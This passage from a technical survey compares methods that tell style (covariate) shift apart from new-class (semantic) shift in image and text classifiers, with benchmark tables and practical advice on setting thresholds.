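The separation is clearest when the datasets swap roles and CIFAR-100 is the training data. On CIFAR-10 photographs, g then reaches only 60.7% and h reaches 79.7%. On SVHN, which also changes the style, g reaches 93.2% and h 88.7%. This is close to the intended pattern, since g barely responds to new classes in a familiar style. But it also shows the weakness of multiplying the two scores, because their product, U, reaches just 71.4% on CIFAR-10, about nine points below the MSP of an ordinary network. Tian and colleagues draw no conclusion from this test and describe the results as close to those of other methods, which is true of h but not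 of U.

### Increasing the blur, the noise and the distance between classes

Tian and colleagues also broke down some results by severity. The table shows AUROCs for CIFAR-10 photographs with motion blur and with shot noise, a kind of graininess typical of poor light.

| Damage | Network | Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | ordinary | g | 58.7 | 64.6 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 72.7 |
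| Motion blur | ordinary | h | 61.0 | 69.8 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 81.4 |
| Motion blur | Geometric ODIN | g | 67.0 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 91.3 |
| Motion blur | Geometric ODIN | h | 59.1 | 68.4 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 82.2 |
| Shot noise | ordinary | g | 59.8 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 75.9 | 79.5 |
| Shot noise | ordinary | h | 68.1 | 75.8 | 85.9 | 88.2 | 91.0 |
| Shot noise | Geometric ODIN | g | 64.8 | 73.2 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 94.6 |
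| Shot noise | Geometric ODIN | h | 68.6 | 76.5 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 93.4 |

In the ordinary network, h outperforms g at every severity of both kinds of damage. So anyone who computes the two scores from an off-the-shelf classifier and interprets them by their names will tend to mistake blur for a change of class. Tian and colleagues take h's advantage as a sign that ordinary networks respond more to the concept component, but it could equally mean that direction responds to style.

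Retraining raises g by almost 19 points for blur at severity 5 and h by less than one, which is the best evidence in the paper that the method acts on length in particular. But within the retrained network, both scores still rise together as blur increases, with g gaining 24 points from the mildest blur to the strongest and h gaining 23.

Shot noise does not clearly separate the two scores. The concept score is ahead at severities 1 and 2, the two are level at 3, and g leads by about a point at 4 and 5. Zoom blur, the only other kind of damage with published results by severity, gives results more like those for motion blur, with g ahead at every severity. But at the two highest severities, g varied by about seven points between runs, more than its lead.

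CIFAR100 Splits, ten groups of new classes ranked by word similarity to the CIFAR-10 classes, provide the matching test for class. Here h rises from 88.2% on the closest group to 95.2% on the most distant one. The covariate score, g, also rises, from 79.1% to 91.2%, but it jumps to 89.5% on the second-closest group and then stays between 88.5% and 91.8%. The closest group contains pickups and buses, which may look enough like trucks to produce long feature vectors. Beyond that group, greater distance in meaning mostly affects h, which supports the intended reading. The level of g does not support it, because a score that catches about nine in ten new-class pairs is still responding to class.

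A comparison of training variants supports the same conclusion. With U as the score, the α-only, β-only and combined networks did about equally well on the splits, and all of them beat the ordinary network. If β improved only the response to style, the β-only network shouldn't have beaten the ordinary one on the splits.

Tian and colleagues concede that both scores can rise and fall together, which they attribute to noise tending to make an image's class ambiguous. That could explain how h behaves under noise, although nobody in these experiments checked how people would label the noisy photographs. It can't explain how g behaves on clean photographs of new classes. Either CIFAR-100 must differ in style more than it seems to, or length must respond to unfamiliar content.

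Results in the earlier Tian paper suggest that length measures how hard an image is for the network more than how different its style is. In a network trained with fixed α and β, the average length was 0.73 for clean CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.66 after a change of brightness, 0.52 with fog and 0.28 with Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell in the same order, from 95% to 94%, 89% and 47%. Across all 15 kinds of damage, the paper reports a correlation of 0.9 between length and accuracy, though the averages it prints give 0.83. Changing the brightness obviously changes an image's style but barely shortened the vectors, presumably because the network could still classify the pictures.

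Every AUROC above measures how well a score separates unfamiliar images from clean photographs of the classes used in training. The operator with the blurred dog and the fox has to separate corrupted photographs of known classes from clean photographs of new ones. A direct test of that would settle much of the question, but none is reported. The combination of g and h might distinguish the two kinds of shift even if each score detects both, but whether it does can't be determined from these figures.

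### Length and direction in other networks

Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, later tested length and direction as detection signals without assigning them to style and class. They split the largest logit into the feature norm (length) and the largest cosine (direction). They trained networks on CIFAR-100 and averaged each score's AUROC over six unfamiliar datasets, including textures, house numbers and scenes. They also varied the last layer and the training loss. A cosine layer removes length from the logits during training. Center loss pulls the features of each class towards their average, and focal loss puts more weight on photographs that the network classifies poorly.

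| Last layer | Loss | Norm alone | Cosine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | standard | 56.9 | 81.8 |
| Ordinary | center | 64.9 | 79.0 |
| Ordinary | focal | 43.9 | 81.5 |
| Cosine | standard | 76.4 | 84.1 |
| Cosine | center | 89.9 | 77.4 |
| Cosine | focal | 69.9 | 90.9 |

In the ordinary network, length is barely better than guessing, even though most of these test sets differ from CIFAR-100 in style as well as class. The full logit scores 81.0%, slightly less than the cosine alone, so including length made detection worse. With a cosine layer and center loss, length is the better signal by 12 points. Tian and colleagues were evidently right that training can make length informative, but the table also shows that how useful each score is depends on the network. *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-Based SoftMax Loss* (Noh et al., 2023) also uses the feature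 norm in a network trained with a cosine-based loss, and combines it with the Mahalanobis distance.

Zhang and Xiang's results on ImageNet fit poorly with the idea that the norm reflects style. In their network with center loss, the norm detected the nature photographs of iNaturalist with an AUROC of 97.9%, but close-ups of textures with only 85.2%. The cosine, from the network with focal loss, detected both about equally well, at 93.8% and 94.4%. Nature photographs surely look more like ImageNet's own pictures than close-ups of textures do, so a style score should have detected the textures more easily.

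Müller and Hein found that new classes often produce longer feature vectors than known ones. They improved detection by scaling all vectors to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance. Across 44 ImageNet networks, the average share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Detection improved in all but three networks.

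Removing the lengths of the feature vectors also helped with artificial noise and plain-coloured images. In three networks, the original detector failed on 5, 10 and 14 of 17 sets of such images, while the version without lengths failed on none. Direction alone was enough to detect some of the most extreme changes of style. The Mahalanobis distance handles length badly, so the gain doesn't prove that length is uninformative. When Müller and Hein halved the length of unfamiliar images' feature vectors in one network, the detector classified every image as familiar.

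*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* goes further by replacing each of an image's feature values with the average value for that rank in familiar images. All the feature vectors then have the same length, so g would be useless, but detection still works. On ImageNet, the AUROC was 86.6% with a ResNet-50, compared with 84.0% for the energy score on unaltered features. With a newer network, ConvNeXt-T, it was 83.3% compared with 69.4%. Much of the information that detectors need must therefore lie in which features are strong.

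The paper also casts doubt on an assumption behind g, that unfamiliar images activate a network more weakly. In three of the four standard test set-ups it examined, familiar images did not have a higher average feature value relative to the spread, although some detectors rely on this difference. Many newer networks also allow negative feature values, which lengthen the vector just as positive ones do, so a long vector does not necessarily mean that the network has found many of the patterns it learned.

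A very long feature vector can be misleading too. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) points out that a detector based on feature density may reject a perfect picture of a cat because its feature norm is unusually high. Under the covariate score, the same picture would count as exceptionally familiar.

### Do these scores measure distribution shift at all?

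*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) objects to all detectors built on classifiers. Logit-based detectors measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose, and feature-based detectors measure how far an image's features lie from those seen in training. Neither quantity shows whether the image came from a different distribution, and the paper argues that better formulas can't fix this.

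One of their examples resembles the fox case. They trained a small network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and showed it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles didn't require learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the features of the two animals largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 53.7%. The paper doesn't test g and h, but both depend only on the features and the fixed class weights, so a dog and a cat with the same feature vector get the same two scores.

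The opposite error also occurs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier's predictions for them are rightly uncertain, even though the photographs come from the training distribution. Logit-based detectors separated these photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. If an image contains two known objects, its feature vector may well point between their classes. Its h would then be low, and the operator would wrongly suspect a new class.

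Li and colleagues estimate how much of the error no detector could remove. They trained a linear classifier on examples from both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD to separate the two datasets by their features. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet images, its AUROC was more than five points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a linear classifier can't compute some functions of the features, such as the length of the feature vector. The shortfall is still sobering, since a deployed detector wouldn't have examples of both datasets to train on.

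Combining signals didn't reliably help either. Li and colleagues added MSP to the Mahalanobis score, which improved texture detection for some networks but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. U is a different combination, but it has the same problem when both of its factors come from overlapping features.

They object to detecting covariate shift for a different reason. Designers choose architectures and training images so that a classifier gives the same answer for a sharp and a blurred photo of a dog. The better this works, the less anyone can tell about blur from the predictions. Forcing the classifier to respond can reduce its accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about a large set of unfamiliar images, its accuracy on images with covariate shift fell by over 10%.

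The two-score approach partly addresses this, because changing the length of a feature vector doesn't change the predicted class (ignoring biases). In principle, a network could keep the blurred dog's feature vector pointing towards "dog" and let the blur change only its length. But h rose under blur, which shows that with Geometric ODIN the direction changed as well. Its accuracy on corrupted photographs was close to that of an ordinary network, at 70.4% compared with 69.8% on CIFAR-10 and 49.2% compared with 50.3% on CIFAR-100.

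Aldomà and colleagues make a related argument about uncertainty. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and pooled their predictions on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% house numbers. Predictions tended to be uncertain for the house numbers, but they were also uncertain for many of the photographs, so a threshold that rejected the house numbers would have rejected many photographs too. The argument applies directly to U, which Tian and colleagues derived as a bound on how far a prediction is from complete uncertainty. Splitting U into g and h divides a measure of uncertainty into two parts, but doesn't make either part an estimate of P(X) or of a change in P(Y|X).

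The scores can still be useful. A photograph with two known objects may deserve a second look even though it comes from the training distribution, and an operator may care more about likely mistakes than about where an image came from. The criticism is mainly a reason not to treat a low g as a diagnosis of the camera.

Aldomà and colleagues conclude that a system should model P(X) as well as P(Y|X). Li and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, and a version of their one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with variance 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar inputs, the value 1 has a density of 0.24 and the value −2 a density of 0.05, so −2 counts as more unusual. But if both kinds of input are equally common, the value 1 is as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while −2 is about 400 times more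 likely to be familiar than unfamiliar. The right ranking depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, and no model of the training data contains that information.

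## Other ways to measure style and class separately

The scores g and h both come from a classifier's final feature vector, and both responded to new styles as well as to new classes. Other methods use different signals, for example the classifier's first layer, the fine detail of the pixels, or how well a second network can remove noise added to the image. Each relies on an assumption about which properties of an image belong to its style and which to its class, and the results depend heavily on how well that assumption holds.

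### Subtracting style from a familiarity score

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a score named SEM, which measures how probable an image's features are and then removes the part due to style. Let x be the features, x_s their semantic part and x_n their non-semantic part, or style. If the two parts vary independently, p(x) = p(x_s) × p(x_n), and taking logarithms gives

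SEM = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

For x, SEM uses the features from the top of the network. For x_n, it uses the first layer, where each filter maps how strongly it responds at every position in the image. The mean and standard deviation of each map describe the image's overall look without recording where anything is. Both probabilities come from Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell curves fitted to the training images. Yang and colleagues first fine-tune the network for ten epochs on ordinary images and altered copies, such as blends of two pictures, to pull the style statistics of ordinary images closer together. The method needs no real examples of shifted images.

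Invented numbers show how the subtraction is supposed to work:

| Image | log p(x) | log p(x_n) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog | −20 | −8 | −12 |
| Blurred dog | −30 | −18 | −12 |
| Fox | −30 | −8 | −22 |

The first column can't distinguish the blurred dog from the fox. SEM is low only for the fox, and log p(x_n) is low only for the blurred dog, so an operator could use them together, much like h and g.

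In a real network, though, x_n isn't a part of x, because the two come from different layers. If the upper layers have learned to remove half the effect of the blur, log p(x) drops only to −25 and SEM rises to −25 + 18 = −7, so the blurred dog is scored as more familiar than the sharp one. A very odd style can wrongly raise the score of a new class in the same way.

SEM was designed for full-spectrum detection, which counts restyled images of known classes as ID and only new classes as OOD. The usual reason, given in *COOkeD*, is that a classifier should be able to label the restyled images. Yang and colleagues built three test collections that follow this convention. The AUROCs below, in percent, are for new classes whose style is fairly close to that of the training images.

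| Training images | Restyled images counted as known | New classes | MSP | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Digits from USPS and SVHN | Letters, clothing | 36.1 | 69.8 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet photographs of the same classes | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 71.6 | 72.5 | 75.7 |
| Chest X-rays from one source | Chest X-rays from two other sources | CT scans, bone X-rays | 21.7 | 80.0 | 97.2 |

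On digits and X-rays, MSP is far below 50%, so it usually gives the new classes higher familiarity scores than the known ones. SEM does much better than MSP on both, but only slightly better on CIFAR-10.

On digits, subtracting the style part added only 1.2 points to the 87.3% AUROC that Yang and colleagues got with log p(x) alone. The subtraction helped more with new classes in a very different style, such as photographs and textures, raising the AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%. But on those images the style statistics alone did better than SEM, reaching 72.6%.

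SEM also fails where one might expect from the invented numbers. With chest X-rays as the training data, it separated the X-rays and their restyled versions from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of only 52.5%, compared with 77.1% for the Mahalanobis detector, even though photographs of everyday objects should be easy to tell from X-rays. When the restyled digits were left out, so that only MNIST counted as known, SEM detected textures with an AUROC of 77.3%, compared with 99.3% for MSP.

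In that simpler test, log p(x_n) alone separated MNIST digits almost perfectly from letters (99.8%) and clothing (99.9%). This casts doubt on its use as a pure style score, because Yang and colleagues chose those two datasets for their similar background style. Either the datasets differ in style more than they seem to, or the first layer's statistics contain information about class.

### Full-spectrum results on larger image sets

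*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 detection methods under common rules and repeated the ImageNet tests in the full-spectrum setting. The repeated tests kept the same new classes but added more known images: 10,000 from ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R, and all of ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. In this setting, most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on the harder new classes.

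| Method | Ordinary photographs as ID | Restyled images included | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | −15.2 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | −12.6 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | −10.3 |
| MOS | 72.9 | 66.2 | −6.7 |

(SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. MOS sorts the classes into groups during training and looks for new classes group by group.)

These drops are consistent with the false alarms that ImageNet-OOD revealed. But the classifier labelled only 54% of the enlarged set of known images correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary ones. Almost half of the images that a detector is supposed to accept would therefore get a wrong label, which is one reason researchers disagree about this setting.

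The best result came from AugMix, which trains a classifier on mixtures of distorted copies of each picture. It raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7% and the classifier's accuracy on the known images by three points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images teach the network to rely less on incidental patterns. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, training on unfamiliar images lowered accuracy under covariate shift but improved detection for most datasets with new classes.

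Newer detectors haven't solved the problem. In April 2026, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* reported full-spectrum tests on ImageNet and a 200-class subset of it. Its method did about as well as others that alter the features before scoring, and the best of them was ASH-S, a variant of a detector from 2022.

In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, the known classes come in many styles, but the new classes don't come in matching ones. The 2025 paper on benchmarks for vision-language models by Noda, Miyai and colleagues fixes this with ImageNet-FS-X. It splits ImageNet's 1,000 classes evenly into known and new, separating similar classes, so that dalmatians are known and Great Pyrenees are new. It then applies the same split to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. Both dalmatians and Great Pyrenees can then appear as drawings, so a detector can't succeed just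 by recognizing drawings.

All nine CLIP-based methods in the study scored lower when the restyled images were added, by 3.7 to 7.3 points. MCM fell from 74.3% to 68.8%. The best method, NegPrompt, which learns text prompts for what a class is not, fell from 81.0% to 75.1%. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The paper concludes that methods adapted with a few training images lose more than those that use none. The evidence for this is slight, because the average losses are close, at 5.9 points with training images and 5.3 without, and the largest single loss belongs to a method that used no training images.

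A method that does well on ImageNet-FS-X may not do well on images from outdoor cameras. The same paper includes a test made from wildlife camera-trap images, in which a new species is the semantic shift and a new camera location is the covariate shift. NegPrompt, which ranked first on ImageNet-FS-X, came last on this test with 57.6%, while NegLabel, which ranked seventh of nine on ImageNet-FS-X, came first with 78.7%. On satellite photographs, no method exceeded 56.5%.

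### Looking for covariate shift in fine detail

Full-spectrum detectors try to ignore style. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, set out to detect it, using the idea that an image's coarse shapes show what it depicts and its fine detail shows how the camera recorded it. A slight blur gives the coarse, low-frequency part of an image, x_L, and subtracting that from the original leaves the high-frequency part, x_H. They define the two shifts as follows:

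- Semantic shift means that P(x_L) changes while P(x_H | x_L) stays about the same.
- Covariate shift means that P(x_H | x_L) changes while P(x_L) stays about the same.

The detector CovariateFlow learns what fine detail normally accompanies a given coarse image. It is a normalizing flow, a reversible network that calculates the exact probability density of its input. It trains on ordinary, unlabeled images and doesn't need access to the classifier.

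Density alone was a poor score. Noise lowers it, but blur raises it because smooth images are easy to predict. Viviers and colleagues therefore add the gradient norm, which measures how sharply the log-density changes when the pixels change. To compute their normalized score distance (NSD), they count how many standard deviations each quantity lies from its average on ordinary images, in either direction, and add the two counts. An image whose log-density is three standard deviations above average and whose gradient norm is two below has an NSD of 5. A high NSD indicates an unfamiliar image. The next table shows the AUROCs for detecting Gaussian blur in CIFAR-10 photographs.

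| Score | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-density | 42.1 | 16.4 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Gradient norm | 56.1 | 75.9 | 81.0 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
| NSD | 50.1 | 69.4 | 77.3 | 82.7 | 89.4 |

At severity 5, log-density rated the blurred photograph as more familiar than a sharp one in about 96% of pairs. NSD corrects this, though it can't detect the mildest blur. Across all 19 types of damage tested, it averaged 74.9%, compared with 69.3% for an ordinary flow that models the whole image and uses the same score.

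We can calculate whether strong blur fits the definition of covariate shift. If a pattern repeats every λ pixels, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of s pixels multiplies its contrast by exp(−2π²s²/λ²). CovariateFlow uses a blur with s = 1 to separate coarse detail from fine detail. Suppose that in a 32-pixel picture of a dog, the body forms a pattern 32 pixels long, the legs repeat every 8 pixels and the fur repeats every 3. The table shows the share of each pattern's contrast that remains in x_L.

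| Pattern | Sharp photograph | Mild blur (s = 0.5) | Strong blur (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body (32 pixels) | 98% | 98% | 72% |
| Legs (8 pixels) | 73% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Fur (3 pixels) | 11% | 6% | 0% |

Mild blur roughly fits the definition of covariate shift, because it removes fine detail such as fur and barely changes the coarse image, x_L. Strong blur also erases the dog's legs from the coarse image, so both P(x_L) and P(x_H | x_L) change. The result is a mixed shift, which is a reasonable label once the dog is unrecognizable. CovariateFlow models only P(x_H | x_L), and its score, NSD, rises steadily with the severity of the blur without indicating when the dog disappears. An operator who sees a high NSD therefore still needs a person or a separate score to determine whether the image shows anything recognizable.

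The assumption has other exceptions. The stripes that distinguish a distant zebra from a horse are fine detail, and so is the small gap that separates a "5" from an "8". Conversely, halving a photograph's contrast weakens its coarse shapes as much as its fine ones. Viviers and colleagues still treat a loss of contrast as a covariate shift. NSD detects the most severe version with an AUROC of 95.9%, but the definition doesn't explain why the detector works in this case.

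### Several measurements from a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from images. Jaziri and colleagues, who showed that single scores lump different shifts together, use such a model to describe each image by many numbers. Their method, DISC, has three steps:

1. Add noise to the image at several strengths, and let the diffusion model clean up each noisy version.
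2. Compare each noisy version with its cleaned one in several ways, including pixel error, similarity of local structure, similarity in the features of another network, and differences in texture and frequency.
3. Put all the results into one long list, which serves as the image's description.

The model restores fine detail at low noise and has to rebuild the main shapes at high noise. A change of texture and a change of object should therefore produce different patterns across noise levels.

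To test this, the team trained a small network to classify the kind of shift from the description. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the kinds were adversarial changes, flips, black pixels, butterflies and handwritten digits. With ImageNet, they were corrupted images, two collections of difficult or new objects, CIFAR-10 photographs and digits. The table gives the network's accuracy.

| Input to the small network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
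|---|---|---|
| Best single score from a classifier | 52.9% | 23.5% |
| All the classifier-based scores together | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| Diffusion model, pixel error only | 38.2% | 39.1% |
| DISC | 71.3% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, DISC's lead over the combined scores is well within the variation between runs. Most of the improvement there comes from using many numbers instead of one, which an operator could do by running several ordinary detectors. On ImageNet, DISC is far ahead, and the single scores do little better than guessing. For detecting a shift without identifying its type, DISC's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 82.6%, slightly below the Mahalanobis detector's 84.2%. On ImageNet it was 74.0%, compared with 65.3% for the best of the other detectors.

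The categories in this test were particular datasets, not "style" and "class". Jaziri and colleagues chose this deliberately, since two changes of style can call for different responses. The small network therefore needs labelled examples of every shift it has to name, and the results don't show how it would classify a kind of damage that wasn't in its training data. Grouping the descriptions by similarity, without labels, put about half of the images in the right group. DISC is also slower than computing a score from a single pass through a classifier, because it cleans up every image several times.

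The theorem about single scores also applies to longer descriptions, because the same proof works when different images share the same list of a hundred numbers. Such matches are rarer with longer lists, which may be enough in practice.

### Detecting a new style without examples of it

In May 2026, Gabetni and colleagues tested how well 22 existing methods detect covariate shift without being given examples of it. The unshifted images were ordinary ImageNet photographs. The shifted images showed the same classes and came from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C and GenImage, which contains pictures made by image generators. The table gives AUROCs for some of the methods and, for comparison, DisCoPatch, which does learn from such examples.

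| Detector | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.5 | 59.2 | 67.0 | 74.7 |
| KNN | 58.3 | 59.5 | 86.0 | 75.0 |
| ViM | 57.9 | 56.0 | 87.1 | 76.3 |
| PaDiM (models the spread of deep features) | 50.3 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 85.6 |
| DiffPath (uses a diffusion model) | 62.4 | 52.6 | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| DisCoPatch (supervised) | 90.6 | 92.9 | 72.0 | 77.7 |

Without examples, every method performs close to chance on ImageNet-V2 and GenImage. This may not matter much for ImageNet-V2, since its photographs look like the originals and few operators would want an alarm for them. It matters more for GenImage if the operator has to spot generated pictures. Drawings (ImageNet-R) and damaged images (ImageNet-C) are easier to detect, but no detector is best on both. The paper reports that several anomaly detectors, the family PaDiM belongs to, exceed 80% on both datasets.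 Its table confirms this only for ImageNet-C, and the best of them reaches 64% on ImageNet-R.

These tests contain no new classes, so a good result shows that a detector flags drawings, but not that it would respond differently to a new class such as foxes. ViM, the best detector on ImageNet-R, also responds to new classes, so an operator can't tell from a low ViM score whether the style or the class is new.

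Gabetni and colleagues' own method, S-PUNA, relaxes the requirement. It needs a set of ordinary images and an unlabelled pool in which some images are shifted. It takes features from the sixth of a vision transformer's twelve blocks, because early blocks mostly capture colours and edges while late ones mostly capture the class. The pool images furthest from the ordinary ones start a "shifted" group, and the nearest ones start an "ordinary" group. In each round, both groups add the pool images most similar to them. When this process stops, S-PUNA trains a small classifier to tell the groups apart, which can then label single images as ordinary or shifted.

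The stopping rule uses spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a group's variation is spread over different directions. According to the paper, the process should stop when this entropy falls, because letting a few ordinary images into the shifted group always lowers it. But the entropy rises if, for example, 90% of the shifted group's variation lies along one direction, 90% of the ordinary group's lies along another, and the two averages are close together, because the ordinary images then spread the variation more evenly.

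The rule still works well in the experiments. S-PUNA's average AUROC over the four ImageNet tests was 98.2% with half of the pool shifted and 91.6% with only 5% shifted. But the trained classifier recognizes mainly the kind of shift that was in its pool. After learning from ImageNet-C, it scored 56.8% on GenImage, and after learning from ImageNet-V2, it scored 70.0% on ImageNet-C. The pool must also be free of new classes. Gabetni and colleagues found that images of new classes lie even further from ImageNet than restyled ones in most blocks, so any fox images in the pool would probably be among the first that the rule puts in the "shifted" group.

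### The same division in text

Researchers can use text to check whether the two shifts need different detectors, because language models estimate a sentence's probability more directly than any model can estimate a photograph's. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) distinguished semantic shift, in which new classes appear, from background shift, in which the changes don't depend on the label. For a classifier of positive and negative reviews, a change from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift. A model of P(X) would react to words like "film" and "book", but a classifier that had learned the true P(Y|X) wouldn't, because these words are equally common in praise and complaint and so cancel out of P(Y|X).

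They compared MSP from a text classifier with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each successive word on average. The two models were about the same size. The rows below are examples from the 14 pairs of datasets.

| Training texts | Test texts | Shift | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | 36 other categories | semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Four types of encyclopedia entry | Ten other types | semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 |
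| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | background | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | background | 77.9 | 67.1 |
| Inference questions (MNLI) | Inference questions (RTE) | background | 68.0 | 76.5 |

Perplexity won 11 of the 12 background pairs, with an average AUROC of 88% against 67% for MSP. The last row is the exception. MSP won both semantic pairs, as expected, but that is only two comparisons. MSP scored low on the business reviews because the classifier trained on SST-2 was confident about them, and Arora and colleagues found that this confidence was justified. The classifier labelled 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, slightly more than it did of SST-2's film reviews.

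Using density to detect changes in style and classifier confidence to detect changes in class works only partly for images. In CovariateFlow, density responded to style, but it was too high for blurred photographs, and it became useful only when unusually high and unusually low densities both counted as deviations. Image classifiers also lose confidence on sketches and damaged photographs of known classes, because they have not learned the true P(Y|X). Even in text, density can fail to flag odd passages. Arora and colleagues found that language models assign high probability to passages with repeated phrases, however odd the passages are.

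### Choosing a method

Which of these methods an operator can use depends largely on how much of the classifier they can access and whether they already have shifted images.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Extra training | Works on | Shift it detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEM | First and top layers | Short fine-tuning, then density models of the training images | Single images | New classes in a fairly ordinary style |
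| Style part of SEM, log p(x_n) | First layer | Same as SEM | Single images | Changes of style, perhaps some changes of class |
| SHE with AugMix | Features and training process | Training with distorted copies | Single images | New classes, with fewer false alarms for restyled known ones |
| NegPrompt | None; CLIP replaces the classifier | Prompts learned from 16 images per class | Single images | New classes, but poorly on camera-trap pictures |
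| CovariateFlow with NSD | None | A flow trained on ordinary images | Single images | Noise, lost contrast and all but mild blur |
| DISC | None | A diffusion model, plus labelled examples to name the shift | Single images, slowly | Kinds of shift for which it has examples |
| KNN or ViM | Features; ViM also needs logits | None beyond statistics of the training images | Single images | Large changes of style and new classes, without telling them apart |
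| S-PUNA | None; uses a vision transformer's middle layer | A small classifier | A pool for training, then single images | The change of style present in the pool |
| Perplexity (text) | None | A language model fine-tuned on ordinary texts | Single texts | Background shift |
| MSP (text) | Output probabilities | None | Single texts | New classes |

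## Acting on the two readings and using labels to settle doubts

A low score is useful only if someone has already decided how to respond to it. Hodge and colleagues want developers to write an update strategy before deployment that sets out the immediate response to each alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the cause. For an operator with the covariate score g and the concept score h, the strategy has four cases.

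| g | h | Likely cause | Response | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A familiar image | Accept the answer | A new class that the network confuses with a known one, or a new labelling rule |
| Low | High | A known class in a new style, such as the blurred dog | Restore the image or adapt the classifier; keep the answer if accuracy on such images is good enough | A new class that activates few features, or a known class with short feature vectors |
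| High | Low | A new class in a familiar style, such as the fox | Send it to a person; add a class if such images keep coming | Two known objects in one picture, or blur in a network without special training |
| Low | Low | A new class in a new style, or damage that hides the class | Reject the answer; have a person look at a sample | Strong blur on a dog that people can still recognize |

The likely causes are only first guesses. Strong motion blur lowered both scores in Tian and colleagues' retrained network and affected h more than g in their ordinary network. A blurred image of a dog can therefore fall in any of the last three rows.

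These mistakes aren't equally serious. If a blurred photo of a dog is sent to a person, the operator loses a little time. If a fox has a low g and a high h, the operator may sharpen the picture, keep the answer "dog" and never learn of the error. As a precaution, the operator can compute both scores again after restoring the image. Sharpening should raise g for a blurred dog but change it little for a fox that was already sharp. This test is less reliable if the restoration program fills in missing detail incorrectly, because it may give the fox a dog's muzzle.

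High readings can mislead too. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign on pictures without ink marks or colour charts, then tested 40 detectors on pictures with them. Most detected marks more easily when they were reddish, like the lesions, than when they were other colours. One detector uses the length of the feature vector, like g, at whichever layer works best. Its AUROC was 75% for red ink but only 53% for green, purple and black ink. The red-ink figure comes from just 22 pictures, but recoloured charts gave a similar result, with 61% for lesion-coloured charts and 47% for black ones.

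The marks that were harder to detect still lowered the classifier's accuracy, purple ink by 20 percentage points and black ink by nine. A normal g therefore doesn't rule out a harmful change of style. Detectors that use the classifier's confidence were less sensitive to colour than those that use features from inside the network. Their AUROC fell by an average of 1.5 points between similar and dissimilar colours, compared with 7.1 points for the feature-based detectors.

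### Setting two thresholds together

To set the thresholds, the operator needs familiar images that the classifier didn't see in training. With 2,000 such images, a threshold just above the 50th-lowest value of g flags 2.5% of them. The rate on future familiar images could be between about 1.8% and 3.2%, because 50 images are a small sample.

Two thresholds raise more false alarms than one. If each flags 5% of familiar images and the scores are independent, an image passes both with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so together they flag 9.75%. At 2.5% each, they flag 1 − 0.975² = 4.9%. An operator who worries more about foxes than about blur could instead allow 1% for g and 4% for h, which gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.96 = 5.0%.

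Since g and h come from the same feature vector, they probably aren't independent. The combined rate then depends on how often both scores flag the same familiar image:

combined rate = rate for g + rate for h − rate at which both flag the same image

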